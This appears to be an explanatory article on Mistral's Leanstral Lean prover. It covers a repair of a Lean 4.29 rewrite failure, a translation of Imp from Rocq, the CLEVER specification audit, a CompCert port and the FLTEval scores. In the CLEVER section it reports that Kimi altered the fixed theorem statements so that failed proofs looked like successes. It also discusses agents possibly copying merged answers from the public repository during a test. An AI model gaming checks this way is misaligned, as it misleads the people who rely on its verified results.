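The last row has an exception. In *reducible defeq and rewrites*, Loreaux (2024) defined `X` as a plain `def` for the natural numbers, gave it their multiplication, and expected `rw [Nat.mul_comm]` to fail on a product in `X`, but it worked. This also surprised Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the Fermat project, who had thought that the whole point of `def` was to prevent such rewrites. Kyle Miller explained that Lean switched to a more permissive setting for implicit arguments. A plain `def` could therefore block `rw` in the visible part of an expression but not in its implicit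 arguments.

The first stage also limits what `abbrev` can do. Moritz R (2026), in *rw through abbrev*, had an abbreviation `evalIn` for a function `eval` and could not use an equation about `evalIn` to rewrite a term with `eval`. The outermost functions have different names, so `rw` finds no match in the first stage and stops before unfolding anything. Mistral's repair works because `T2` is inside an argument, which only the second stage checks.

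### The change in Lean 4.29

The announcement does not explain why a script that used to compile stopped compiling. If `def` alone blocked `rw`, the script would never have worked. *Lean 4.29.0* (2026), the official release notes in the Lean Language Reference, explains the break. Change 12179 stopped Lean from switching to the permissive setting for implicit arguments. The notes for the first release candidate, of 17 February, already list this change, so it was in place well before rc6.

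Mistral never names this change, so the link to the Stack Exchange script is an inference, but a strong one. The version and the failing tactic match, and the fix, making the alias reducible, is what the new rule requires. *Simp and rw regressions in 4.29.0-rc2* (IntGrah, 2026) describes a closely similar failure. IntGrah had defined `Opt X` with a plain `def` as a type built from two others. A `simp` proof about it worked in a 4.28 release candidate but failed in 4.29.0-rc2, leaving the absurd-looking goal `id = id`. Robin Arnez explained that the two sides had different hidden types, `Opt X` and its definition, and that Lean no longer unfolded `Opt X` at the ordinary setting as it had before.

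Lean's developers called the change "quite disruptive" in the release notes and gave two reasons for it. The permissive comparisons made Lean's speed unpredictable, and they hid many places where libraries relied on unfolding a definition they were supposed to treat as separate. The second reason applies to `T2`, whose author had given a type a new name and then, probably without noticing, used a proof that depended on the two names being interchangeable.

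The kernel would still accept the old proof term, but the tactic can no longer build it.

### What Leanstral did

Mistral reports that Leanstral first wrote test code that reproduced the failure. It then traced the failure to definitional equality, identified the `def` as the obstacle, proposed replacing it with `abbrev`, and explained why to the user.

The agent has to test the reconstruction above under the Lean version that fails. The reconstruction compiles in Lean 4.28, so an agent that tested it there would conclude that nothing was wrong. A Lean project names its version in a file called `lean-toolchain`. Under the failing version, the agent can find the cause quickly by changing one thing at a time in a file of a few lines, for example by replacing `def` with `abbrev` and checking whether the error goes away.

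Reproducing the failure also helped because Leanstral had no training data on rc6, although the advice it gave was older than that release. In December 2025 Moritz R (2025), in *How to turn abbrev into def*, had changed an alias the other way, from `abbrev` to `def`, and found that `simp` no longer applied a lemma although `rw` still worked. Arnez answered that `simp` looks through an `abbrev` but not a `def`. Applying this rule to `rw` would give the wrong answer about hidden arguments in 4.28 but the right one in 4.29. That may be how Leanstral found the correct repair while leaving out half of the explanation. A user who read only its rationale would know how to fix this file, but not that other aliases in the project might break for the same reason, or that an option exists to restore the old behaviour.

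### Other repairs and their costs

There were at least five other ways to get the reconstructed example through Lean 4.29:

| Repair | What it affects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `abbrev T2 := List Bool` | Every use of `T2` | `T2` stops being a separate type for automation |
| `@[implicit_reducible] def T2 := List Bool` | Hidden arguments wherever `T2` occurs | Does not help where `T2` blocks a match in a visible part |
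| `set_option backward.isDefEq.respectTransparency false in` before the theorem | One theorem, or a whole project if set there | The mismatch remains, and Lean may drop the option |
| `change List.length (α := List Bool) (L2 n) = n` before `rw` | One rewrite | The author must repeat it at each failure |
| `erw [h]`, a more forceful `rw` | One rewrite | Slower matching, and the mismatch remains |
| `exact h` instead of `rw [h]` | One proof step | Works only if `h` is already the whole goal |

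Another drawback of the `change` line is that a later reader may well delete it as useless, because it replaces the goal with a definitionally equal one that looks the same on screen. If the author controls the lemma, it is better to state the lemma for `T2`, or for lists of any type, which avoids the mismatch.

Leanstral chose well for a script in which `T2` is only a shorthand. The change is one word long, fixes every similar rewrite, and expresses what the author presumably meant. In a larger library, the same edit could do harm. Lean keeps a record of which operations each type supports, such as comparison or printing, and searches it automatically. With a plain `def`, a library can give `T2` its own way of comparing lists without affecting `List Bool`. With `abbrev`, the search unfolds the name and may find the comparison for either type. The tactic `grind` also unfolds reducible definitions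 eagerly, according to *Reducibility* in the Lean Language Reference. The `implicit_reducible` marking avoids the first problem, because Lean's documentation specifies that the search does not unfold definitions marked this way. Mistral reports no sign that Leanstral weighed these alternatives.

The option that restores the old behaviour is the quickest way to get a large project compiling. Mathlib has one script that tries to compile a project and puts the option before each declaration that fails without it, and another that removes the option where it is no longer needed. The release notes recommend limiting the option to single files or declarations, so that the remaining mismatches are easy to find.

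In February there was also a case for leaving a broken proof alone. Arnez passed on the Lean team's advice that other projects should not yet move to 4.29.0-rc1, which was rougher than most release candidates. Some of the failures were faults in Lean. When Violeta Hernández asked in the discussion Wang started whether the behaviour described was a bug, Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, said yes and pointed to a tentative fix. An agent that rewrote the user's proof in such a case would have been repairing the wrong thing. The `T2` failure, however, looks like intended behaviour, and waiting for the final release on 27 March would not have fixed it.

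Repairs like this one are still needed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the August release turned on another check of the same kind by default, and this change is the most likely to need attention when upgrading a project.

### How much one repair proves

Mistral chose this example and did not say in its announcement how many others it tried or how often Leanstral failed on them. The announcement also includes no session log, so the number of attempts and the time they took are unknown. The example shows that the March model could, at least once, diagnose a failure in a version of Lean newer than its training data. This is useful because a model that relied on memory alone would get worse with every Lean release. But the fault was in a single line, and experienced users were already giving beginners the same fix. The example doesn't show how well Leanstral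 would do when fifty files fail for several different reasons.

A better test was available at the time. The move to 4.29 had left many declarations in Mathlib that compiled only with the old behaviour switched back on, and Kim Morrison, another of Lean's developers, had invited everyone to help remove these workarounds. Tan submitted a change that removed eight. Lean can check each removal, so an agent's success rate would have been easy to measure. Some would also have required harder judgement than `T2` did. Eric Wieser argued in the same discussion that more than half of the workarounds were needed because of problems with the new feature, not misuse of aliases in Mathlib, so the right response to those might have been a bug report.

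## Translating a small programming language from Rocq and proving a program correct

In its second March demonstration, Mistral AI asked Leanstral to translate the definitions of Imp, a small teaching language, into Lean. The definitions come from *Imp* (2010), a textbook chapter written for Rocq, an older proof assistant then called Coq. The March model translated them, then translated and proved a theorem about an Imp program that adds 2 to a variable. Unlike in the repair task, where the user's definitions were already in Lean, the model wrote the Lean definitions itself, and Lean cannot check that they match the Rocq originals.

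### Imp and its evaluation rules

An Imp program is a command. A command can do nothing, assign a value to a variable, run two commands in sequence, choose between two commands, or repeat a command while a condition holds. Variables hold natural numbers, and a state is a function that gives the current value of each variable. The expression `update st l n` is the state `st` with variable `l` set to `n`.

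The chapter defines what a command does with a relation, `ceval c st st'`, which means that command `c`, started in state `st`, can end in state `st'`. The more obvious choice is a function that takes a command and a starting state and returns the final state. But Rocq accepts only functions that always return something, and a loop may run forever without reaching a final state. Before introducing the relation, the chapter works around this with a counter that cuts off long evaluations.

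This is an inductive relation, which means that a list of rules defines it and that it holds only where finitely many uses of those rules establish it. Leanstral's version has seven rules. Three of them, with shorter variable names, are:

```lean
inductive ceval : com → state → state → Prop where
  | E_Ass (st : state) (a : aexp) (n : Nat) (l : ident)
      (h : aeval a st = n) :
      ceval (.CAss l a) st (update st l n)
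  | E_WhileEnd (b : bexp) (st : state) (c : com)
      (h : beval b st = false) :
      ceval (.CWhile b c) st st
  | E_WhileLoop (st st' st'' : state) (b : bexp) (c : com)
      (h1 : beval b st = true) (h2 : ceval c st st')
      (h3 : ceval (.CWhile b c) st' st'') :
      ceval (.CWhile b c) st st''
  -- four more rules
```

`E_Ass` covers assignment. If the expression `a` has the value `n` in state `st`, then assigning `a` to `l` leads from `st` to the same state with `l` set to `n`. `E_WhileEnd` applies when a loop's condition is false, and the state stays unchanged. `E_WhileLoop` applies when the condition is true. If the loop's body leads from `st` to `st'`, and the same loop started in `st'` ends in `st''`, then the loop started in `st` ends in `st''`.

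If X starts at 2, the derivation for a loop that subtracts 1 from X until X is 0 uses `E_WhileLoop` twice and `E_WhileEnd` once. A loop whose condition is always true can only use `E_WhileLoop`, and each use requires another, so no finite derivation exists and the relation holds for no final state.

Leanstral also defined a notation, so that `c / st ⇒ st'` means `ceval c st st'`. It could not copy the Rocq line directly, because a low precedence number makes a symbol bind tightly in Rocq but loosely in Lean. The other differences from the original look harmless. Leanstral names variables with strings such as `"X"`, where the chapter uses numbers in a wrapper, and its `aeval` takes the expression before the state instead of after it. All seven rules match the Rocq ones in meaning if `aeval`, `beval` and `update` do too, but the announcement does not print the Lean definitions of those three.

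### The statement and proof of `plus2_spec`

The program and the theorem's statement look like this, with more descriptive names for the hypotheses:

```lean
def plus2 : com := .CAss "X" (.APlus (.AId "X") (.ANum 2))

theorem plus2_spec (st st' : state) (n : Nat)
    (hx : st "X" = n) (hrun : plus2 / st ⇒ st') :
    st' "X" = n + 2
```

The program `plus2` assigns to X the sum of X and 2. The theorem is that if X has the value n in the starting state and `plus2` can lead from that state to `st'`, then X has the value n + 2 in `st'`. Leanstral's proof has six steps. The table uses `m` for the value that the program assigns, which Leanstral confusingly also called `n`.

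| Step | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `change ceval (.CAss "X" (.APlus (.AId "X") (.ANum 2))) st st' at hrun` | Replaces the name `plus2` with its definition | `hrun` is now about an assignment |
| `cases hrun with`, followed by the case `E_Ass _ _ m l h` | Finds which rules could have produced `hrun` | `h` gives the value of X + 2 in `st` as `m`; the goal is `update st "X" m "X" = n + 2` |
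| `have : aeval (.APlus (.AId "X") (.ANum 2)) st = m := h` | Restates `h` under the name `this` | No change to the goal |
| `simp only [aeval] at this` | Works out the expression | `this : st "X" + 2 = m` |
| `rw [update]` | Replaces `update` with its definition | The left side becomes `m` if `"X"` equals `"X"`, and the old value otherwise |
| `simp [← this, hx]` | Replaces `m` with `st "X" + 2`, then `st "X"` with `n` | No goals left |

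The main step in the proof is `cases`, which works because the relation is inductive. If `hrun` holds, one of the seven rules must have produced it. Lean discards six of them because they apply to other kinds of command. The remaining rule, `E_Ass`, requires `st'` to be the starting state with X updated, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

A comment in Leanstral's code wrongly attributes the first step to Lean's equation compiler. The equation compiler processes definitions written with pattern matching, while the `change` tactic used in this step only checks that the old and new statements are definitionally equal. Lean ignores comments, so a successful check doesn't show that the explanations a model writes next to its proof are correct.

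The textbook's proof uses the same idea in fewer steps. After naming the hypotheses, it uses Rocq's counterpart of `cases`, substitutes, and applies the lemma `update_eq`, which the chapter leaves for students to prove. Leanstral unfolded `update` instead, which is reasonable for one theorem, but anyone proving more about Imp would want the lemma.

People at Mistral gave Leanstral the Rocq definitions and the Rocq statement without its proof, and Leanstral wrote the Lean definitions, notation, statement and proof. But the original proof is on the same public page as the definitions, so the model may have seen it in training, and it is short enough for a beginner to write. The demonstration is therefore decent evidence that the March model could translate a chapter of definitions, but weak evidence that it could find proofs. The chapter's theorem that a command cannot end in two different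 states, or its exercise of proving that a certain infinite loop never stops, would test that better because both need induction over the rules.

### What the statement leaves out

`plus2_spec` does not say that the program terminates. The final state appears only in a hypothesis, so the theorem is about what happens if the program ends. Replace `plus2` with the infinite loop, and the statement is still true, because `hrun` can then never hold. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. A statement that includes termination has to assert that a final state exists:

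```lean
theorem plus2_total (st : state) :
    ∃ st', ceval plus2 st st' ∧ st' "X" = st "X" + 2
```

The infinite loop fails this one.

The original theorem also constrains only the variable X, so a program that adds 2 to X and then sets Y to 0 would satisfy it. Requiring `st'` to equal `update st "X" (n + 2)` would rule that out. The theorem also doesn't cover overflow, because Imp's numbers can grow without limit, unlike those in most real languages.

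All of this comes from the textbook's statement, which Leanstral translated faithfully. The textbook uses the statement as a first exercise in reasoning about programs.

Mistakes in the translated definitions would be harder to notice. Suppose Leanstral had omitted the rule `E_Ass`. Then no assignment could produce a resulting state, the hypothesis `hrun` could never hold, and Lean would accept an even shorter proof of the theorem. A reader can rule this out by comparing seven rules with the originals, but comparing thousands of definitions by eye would be much harder.

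One solution is to prove that the translation is correct. The company Theorem did this in its *lf-lean* project for all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, the textbook volume that includes the Imp chapter. For each Rocq definition or statement, a program generates a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. An AI agent writes the Lean version, a converter translates it back into Rocq, and the agent proves in Rocq that the result matches the original.

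Two data types match if there are conversions in both directions that undo each other. This test is too weak for theorems because any two true statements pass it, so `True` would count as a translation of "this compiler is correct". The generated theorems therefore also require the two statements to correspond part by part.

The agents completed 1,237 of the statements without help. A person spent about 15 hours on six very hard ones, and the agents then finished the rest. The proofs took about 215,000 lines for 25,000 lines of Lean. Gross (2026) reports in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* that an earlier version had about 720,000 lines of proof for 60,000 lines of Lean. He posted that version in January, so a Lean translation of the textbook had been public for two months before Mistral's demonstration.

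### A false lemma without Lean

Version 1.5 used no tools to write the sample answer about a counter on Mistral AI's model card. It was asked to define the transition rules of a state machine as an inductive proposition, but not told which machine, so it made one up. In its first attempt, a counter at s may move to s + 1 or to 2s, and an extra rule lets it stay at 0, which is redundant because doubling 0 already gives 0. The model then tried to prove that every positive number is reachable from 0. The proof breaks off at a comment that calls it messy, and the answer attributes the failure to "simplification issues".

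The real trouble was that the lemma is false. A single transition from 0 leads only to 0 or 1. The model did not notice, and proposed a simpler machine with the same mistake. In slightly different notation, it looks like this:

```lean
inductive CounterTrans : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | valid (k : Nat) : CounterTrans k (k + 1)

theorem reach_positive (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n) : CounterTrans 0 n
```

In place of a proof there is only a comment. For n = 2 the lemma claims `CounterTrans 0 2`, which the machine's only rule cannot produce. Lean can check this refutation:

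```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n > 0, CounterTrans 0 n := by
  intro h
  have h2 : CounterTrans 0 2 := h 2 (by decide)
  cases h2
```

The last line uses the main tactic from the proof of `plus2_spec`, where one rule fitted the hypothesis. No rule fits here, so the assumption is contradictory and the proof is complete.

With Lean available, the model would probably have found its mistake quickly. In the inductive step the goal is `CounterTrans 0 (k + 1)`, but the rule produces `CounterTrans k (k + 1)`, and these agree only when k is 0. An agent that sees this goal can work out what is missing, which is a way to chain transitions:

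```lean
inductive Reaches : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | refl : ∀ n, Reaches n n
  | step : ∀ a b c, Reaches a b → CounterTrans b c → Reaches a c
```

Under `Reaches`, 0 does reach every n, and induction proves it. The script on the card uses the high reasoning setting, so a low setting doesn't explain the mistake. Still, this is one answer to a vague request, which is weak evidence of how often version 1.5 makes such mistakes.

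The model could also make the lemma provable in a bad way, by adding a rule to `CounterTrans` that lets the counter jump from 0 to any number. Lean would accept the definition and the proof because a machine with such jumps is mathematically valid, even though the counter described in the answer goes up one step at a time. As with the factorial that always returned 1, only someone who knows what the definition is for can tell that it is wrong.

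### Half the specifications in a benchmark were wrong

Experts make this kind of mistake too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a formal reference specification written by a person. An agent must write its own specification from the English, prove it equivalent to the reference, write the program, and prove that the program satisfies the reference. The audit used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each with lean-lsp-mcp. It did not use Leanstral.

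The audit found 80 reference specifications that were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. A program that always returns "YES" satisfies one of them. Another requires the smallest prime, although the English description specifies the largest, and a third describes decryption instead of encryption.

In 48 of the 80, the cause was a pitfall of writing Lean, most often confusing "and" with "if … then". One problem involves division by a number p, which has to be positive. The reference specification is, in effect, `0 < p ∧ result is correct`. This requires p to be positive for every input, so no program can satisfy it when p = 0. Writing `0 < p → result is correct` instead requires a correct result only when p is positive. The hypotheses of `plus2_spec` work like this arrow.

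Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Claude certified a program in 34 of the flawed problems, GPT-5.4 in 33 and Kimi in 24. This happened most with specifications that were too weak, because those are easier to satisfy. Sosso and colleagues caught more of the errors by comparing the reference with a second specification that an agent had written from the English alone. That comparison can also fail. In three cases an agent's specification had the same mistake as the reference, and CLEVER's test treats two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either.

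Mistral's plan is for people to state what they want and for the machine to do the rest. The audit is awkward for that plan, because the people got half of the statements wrong, while Claude, with some written guidance, produced a defensible specification for 157 of the 161 problems. That figure rests partly on the agents' own judgement. It nevertheless suggests that a model should draft the specification, or at least a second one to compare, and that a person should settle the differences. (A model can also infer specifications from existing code, as version 1.5 did in its search for Rust bugs.)

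CLEVER may have more errors than most benchmarks. In an earlier, less thorough study, the same group used provers and found 6 errors among 189 problems from another benchmark, VERINA. Many of CLEVER's flaws affect only unusual inputs, such as an empty list.

Early in the audit, Kimi often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits made failures look like successes until Sosso and colleagues added a check for them. Checks on finished proofs can stop an agent from altering a fixed statement, but they cannot catch a statement that was wrong from the start.

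### Porting a verified C compiler

By November 2026, agents were translating far larger Rocq projects than Imp. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, describe a Lean port of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Its main theorem has the form

$$\forall p, a, \xi:\quad \operatorname{compile}(p) = \mathrm{OK}(a) \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{BackwardSim}\big(C_\xi(p),\, A_\xi(a)\big)$$

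Here p is a C program, a is the assembly program that the compiler produces, and ξ describes calls to outside code. The conclusion is that every behaviour of the assembly program matches one allowed for the C program, unless the C program has already run into undefined behaviour. Like `plus2_spec`, the theorem is conditional, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Tests on real programs are therefore still necessary. The port passed all 139 applicable tests from CompCert's suite and correctly compiled six larger programs, including the database SQLite.

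The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol and, from 17 September, GPT-6-astra. One expert directed them for about six weeks.

| Measure | CompCert4Lean |
|---|---|
| Rocq source | 149,038 lines in 154 modules |
| Lean result | 391,963 lines in 173 modules |
| Proof obligations completed | 4,908 of 4,908 |
| Agent sessions | 12,435 |
| Recorded tokens | 83.5 billion, mostly cached input |
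| Messages from the expert | 1,071, of which three gave technical direction |

The true token count is higher, because about 3,000 sessions have no usage record. Nearly 59% of the recorded tokens went to checking and repairing the translated definitions and statements, more than twice the share used for the automated proving that followed. The first audit showed why this was necessary. The project had built without errors, but 1,091 theorem statements had turned into `True`, which agents could have "proved" in a single step.

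Eleven broad rounds of review missed a few mistakes. One theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two of its assumptions in translation. When agents tried to prove the theorem, they found a counterexample, much like n = 2 for the lemma about the counter. They had the kernel check the counterexample and then restored the assumptions.

Some of CompCert has no direct equivalent in Lean. The Rocq version represents the events of a program that runs forever as an infinite data structure, which Lean 4.33 supports only for propositions. The agents replaced it with a function that takes a position in the sequence and returns the event there. They then had to show that the proofs that used the old structure still worked. Imp's rules, by contrast, carry over almost symbol for symbol.

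Such results still require a lot of organisation and computing. Wang and colleagues cite ITPEval, a benchmark of translation between proof assistants, on which GPT-5.5 translated only 36 of 696 proofs from real libraries, given one attempt at each.

Wang and colleagues checked their translation by comparing the two compilers' behaviour. Unlike Theorem, they did not prove that the translation matches the original. On 18,807 test programs with optimisation switched on, both compilers produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. The tests do not cover the Lean definition of what a C program means. The evidence for that definition is the agents' own line-by-line comparison with the Rocq source.

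## Completing pull requests to the Fermat's Last Theorem project

Mistral AI made FLTEval to test models on proof engineering within an existing project. Its tasks come from pull requests, or proposed changes, to a Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Most proof engineering happens in projects that people have been building for years, where new work has to use the existing definitions and later work will rely on it. By contrast, nothing else in Lean depended on the March Leanstral's translation of Imp.

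According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote this in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a gap, which Wiles spent a year closing, eventually working with his former student Richard Taylor. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started the Lean project in 2024. Buzzard and Taylor (2025) describe it in the project's repository, *FLT*, as an ongoing formalisation. The plan for its first phase alone is 86 pages long, according to Anthropic.

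### What the model has to supply

To make a pull request, a contributor edits a copy of the repository and submits the differences. The maintainers then merge them, ask for changes or decline. Buzzard's repository has received at least 744 pull requests. An invented one, for a project that has no even numbers yet, might add this:

```lean
/-- The even natural numbers. -/
def evens : Set ℕ := {n | ∃ k, n = 2 * k}

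theorem evens_zero : 0 ∈ evens := ⟨0, rfl⟩

theorem evens_add (a b : ℕ) (ha : a ∈ evens) (hb : b ∈ evens) :
    a + b ∈ evens := by
  obtain ⟨j, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨j + k, by ring⟩
```

This defines a set, states that it contains 0 and the sum of any two of its members, and proves both statements. In its March announcement, Mistral AI describes the FLTEval task as completing all the formal proofs in each pull request and correctly defining the new mathematical concepts it introduces. In this example, the model would presumably receive the file with `sorry` in place of the set's definition and both proofs.

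Lean can grade the proofs, but the definition is harder to grade. If the model defines `evens` as the set of all natural numbers, both theorems are true and very easy to prove. Adding theorems that 2 is in the set and 1 is not would rule out this answer, but the set of all natural numbers except 1 would still pass.

Mistral used a modified copy of the checker *SafeVerify* when training version 1.5. SafeVerify's documented rules require a submitted definition to have the right name and type, but if the original body was `sorry`, any body is accepted. A benchmark that graded this way would accept any wrong version of `evens` that satisfies the listed theorems. A stricter benchmark could require a proof that the model's definition is equivalent to the one the maintainers merged, or have a person judge it. Mistral does not say which method FLTEval uses.

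The March and July announcements also leave out the number of tasks, the scoring rule and the budget for each attempt, and the model card for version 1.5 doesn't mention FLTEval. It is therefore unclear whether a model that proves nine of the ten theorems in a pull request gets partial credit or none. Mistral says it open-sourced the benchmark in July, so the task files and scoring code should answer these questions.

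Small differences in scores are harder to interpret when there are few tasks. The choice of tasks alone would give a score of 22% a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 50 tasks, or about 2 with 500.

A correct definition with complete proofs may still not be ready to merge. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark built from Mathlib's review history, tests whether a system can tell which pull requests are ready for the library when all of them already compile. Contributions to Mathlib have to be reusable, documented and consistent with the surrounding code. A model could prove `evens_add` correctly and still get a request for changes because Mathlib already has a general notion of evenness. FLTEval, as Mistral describes it, covers the definitions and proofs but not this kind of review.

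### The March results

Mistral compared the March Leanstral with three Claude models and three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The attempts column gives the number of tries at each task:

| Model | Attempts | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral, March version | 1 | 21.9 | $18 |
| Leanstral, March version | 2 | 26.3 | $36 |
| Leanstral, March version | 4 | 29.3 | $72 |
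| Leanstral, March version | 8 | 31.0 | $145 |
| Leanstral, March version | 16 | 31.9 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Apparently 1 | 23.0 | $184 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently 1 | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apparently 1 | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| GLM5 | Not stated | About 16.6 | Not stated |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not stated | About 20.1 | Not stated |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 25.4 | Not stated |

The March model did better in one attempt than GLM5 and Kimi K2.5 did at their best, although each of them has at least six times as many parameters. It also beat Qwen3.5's four-attempt score in two attempts. Mistral describes four attempts by Leanstral or Qwen3.5 as the same "cost level", which probably understates Leanstral's efficiency. Qwen3.5 activates 17 billion parameters for each token, so an attempt by Qwen3.5 needs more than twice as much arithmetic as one of the same length by Leanstral.

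The dollar figures are harder to interpret. Mistral offered Leanstral on a "free/near-free" endpoint, so $18 isn't what a user would have paid, and the company doesn't say what price per token it assumed. The Claude costs presumably reflect Anthropic's ordinary prices.

### How pass@k works

The scores for several attempts are pass@k scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. The usual way to estimate pass@k is to make n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and count the successes c:

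$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname{average\ over\ tasks}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all failed. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and 4 succeed. There are 120 ways to pick two attempts, and in 66 of them both failed, so pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 45%. Pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 96%. If the benchmark has only one other task, and the model never solves it, the average pass@1, pass@2 and pass@8 are 12.5%, 22.5% and 48%, and more attempts can't raise the average above 50%.

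Leanstral's scores follow this pattern. If every task had the same 21.9% chance of success on each try, 16 attempts would solve 98% of them, but the March model reached 31.9. If the score is a percentage of tasks, the first two rows of the table also show how consistent the model was. Two attempts would solve 43.8% of tasks if they never solved the same one. They solved 26.3%, so both succeeded on the difference, 17.5%. When one attempt at a task succeeded, another therefore had about an 80% chance of succeeding. The March model solved some pull requests nearly every time and never solved most of the others.

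Pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. A student who gives eight different answers to an exam question, one of them right, does not know the answer. If the statement is fixed in advance, a script can check all eight attempts in Lean and keep any that passes. In the Hacker News discussion of Mistral AI's release, a reader called ainch suggested that this makes Lean one of the few cases where pass@k makes sense.

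Mistral's description of Lean as a "perfect verifier" in this role is too strong for FLTEval. If eight attempts produce three different definitions of a new concept, Lean may accept all three, so someone has to read them to choose the right one. Pass@8 counts the task as solved if any of the three is right, even if the user would have chosen another. On pull requests with new definitions, the multi-attempt scores may therefore overstate what a user would get without extra review.

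### What the extra attempts cost

Mistral writes that Opus costs "92 times" as much as Leanstral. This figure compares Opus's $1,650 with the $18 cost of a single Leanstral attempt, which scored 17.7 points lower than Opus. At 16 attempts, where Leanstral came closest to Opus, Opus costs 5.7 times as much and scores 7.7 points higher.

The comparison with the smaller Claude models is fairer and still favors Leanstral. With two attempts, the March version scored higher than Haiku at about a fifth of the cost, and higher than Sonnet at about a fifteenth of the cost.

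Mistral also writes that Leanstral "continues to scale linearly" beyond two attempts. Its own table contradicts this, as a reader called igravious pointed out on Hacker News:

| Change | Extra points | Extra cost | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 attempts | 4.4 | $18 | $4 |
| From 2 to 4 attempts | 3.0 | $36 | $12 |
| From 4 to 8 attempts | 1.7 | $73 | $43 |
| From 8 to 16 attempts | 0.9 | $145 | $161 |
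| From 16 Leanstral attempts to Opus | 7.7 | $1,360 | $177 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts raised the March model's score by less than the one before. If the gains kept halving, the score would never pass 33. Linear scaling, at 4.4 points for each additional attempt, would have produced a score of 88 after 16 attempts. A gain of 4.4 points for each doubling would have produced 39.5, almost level with Opus. By the last doubling, an extra point from running Leanstral more times cost nearly as much as an extra point from switching to Opus, and switching could raise the score much further.

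A user can save some money by stopping as soon as an attempt passes. On the March figures, running up to 16 attempts would then cost roughly $210 instead of $290, assuming that every attempt costs the same. The saving is modest because most of the money goes on tasks the model never solves.

### Price against quality

On Hacker News, jasonjmcghee objected that Leanstral did significantly worse than Opus even though Mistral had trained it specifically for this work. Paying about six times as much for the better model seemed "totally worth it" to him or her. Another commenter, andai, asked why anyone who wanted correct code would care that a weak model was cheap.

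Some replies changed the subject to control. One reader noted that companies often can't send confidential code to an outside provider, and another pointed out that anyone can run Leanstral on their own machine. Jasonjmcghee answered that most people he knew who had tried to switch to local models had gone back to Claude or Codex. Confidentiality and control are good reasons for some organisations to use Leanstral, but they don't answer the objection for a mathematician whose work is public anyway.

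A better answer to andai's question is that Lean rejects failed proofs, so they waste only tokens and waiting time. The user also loses the proofs that a weaker model never finds. In ordinary programming, by contrast, a cheap model's mistakes can end up in the product, so lower quality costs more later.

A team could therefore use both models, giving every task to the March Leanstral once, for $18 in total, and sending only the failures to Opus. Leanstral solves 21.9% of the tasks, so at Opus's average cost per task the rest would cost about $1,290. The total is about a fifth less than using Opus for everything, and the expected score is at least as high. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, since the tasks Leanstral can solve are likely to be the ones Opus finishes quickly. This approach also works only where Lean can check whether an attempt succeeded, which again excludes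 doubtful definitions.

On Hacker News, patall asked whether splitting four attempts among Leanstral, Kimi and Qwen would work better than giving all four to Leanstral. Andai replied that mixing models had worked well elsewhere, and worked better when the models solved fewer of the same problems. That makes sense here because Leanstral's second attempt often succeeds on the same tasks as its first.

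*AIProver* offers direct evidence for dividing the work between a general coding agent, which plans and breaks up the task, and a specialist, which writes the Lean. To build the specialist, its researchers started with Leanstral 1.5 and an adapted Mistral Vibe, then trained the model further. On translating research mathematics into Lean, adding the specialist raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 34.1% to 62.4%. This also cost 21% less than pairing Codex with Numina-Lean-Agent, which scored 44.5%. The saving comes from giving work to a model on local GPUs, so a team that has to buy the GPUs first may not see it.

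### Mistral's harness and a public repository

Mistral ran FLTEval in the standard version of Vibe, which it builds for its own models. The announcement seems to imply that Mistral ran Anthropic's Claude models in Vibe too. If so, they may have scored lower than they would have in Claude Code, where they normally work. Mistral does not say whether it installed lean-lsp-mcp, which it had trained the March Leanstral to use.

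The choice of harness can make a large difference. In the *AIProver* tests, Claude Code scored 72.5% with Numina-Lean-Agent and 54.3% with OpenGauss, another system for Lean. That 18.2-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Opus and a single attempt by the March Leanstral on FLTEval. Because the benchmarks differ, these figures don't show how much Opus would gain in another harness, but they make the ranking of models with close scores, such as Haiku and Sonnet, rather uncertain.

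The other problem is that Buzzard's repository is public, so once the maintainers merge a pull request, anyone can read the answer, including the companies that collect training data. A model may have been trained on the exact definition and proof that FLTEval requires. This could help any of the models in the table, and nobody outside the companies can say which one it helped most.

An agent with a shell and an internet connection could also download the current repository and copy the answer during the test. Mistral does not say in its announcements whether it blocked this. It would help to use only pull requests from after the newest model's training cutoff and to run the tasks without network access.

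Even Opus failed most of the tasks, so contamination can't have been complete. The scores are still reasonable evidence that the March version of Leanstral could do useful work in a real repository, but weaker evidence of how it would do in a private one, whose definitions it had never seen.

### Version 1.5

In July, Mistral AI reported that version 1.5 scored 28.9 at pass@1 and 43.2 at pass@8. The pass@1 score is 7 points higher than the March model's and about the same as that model achieved with four attempts.

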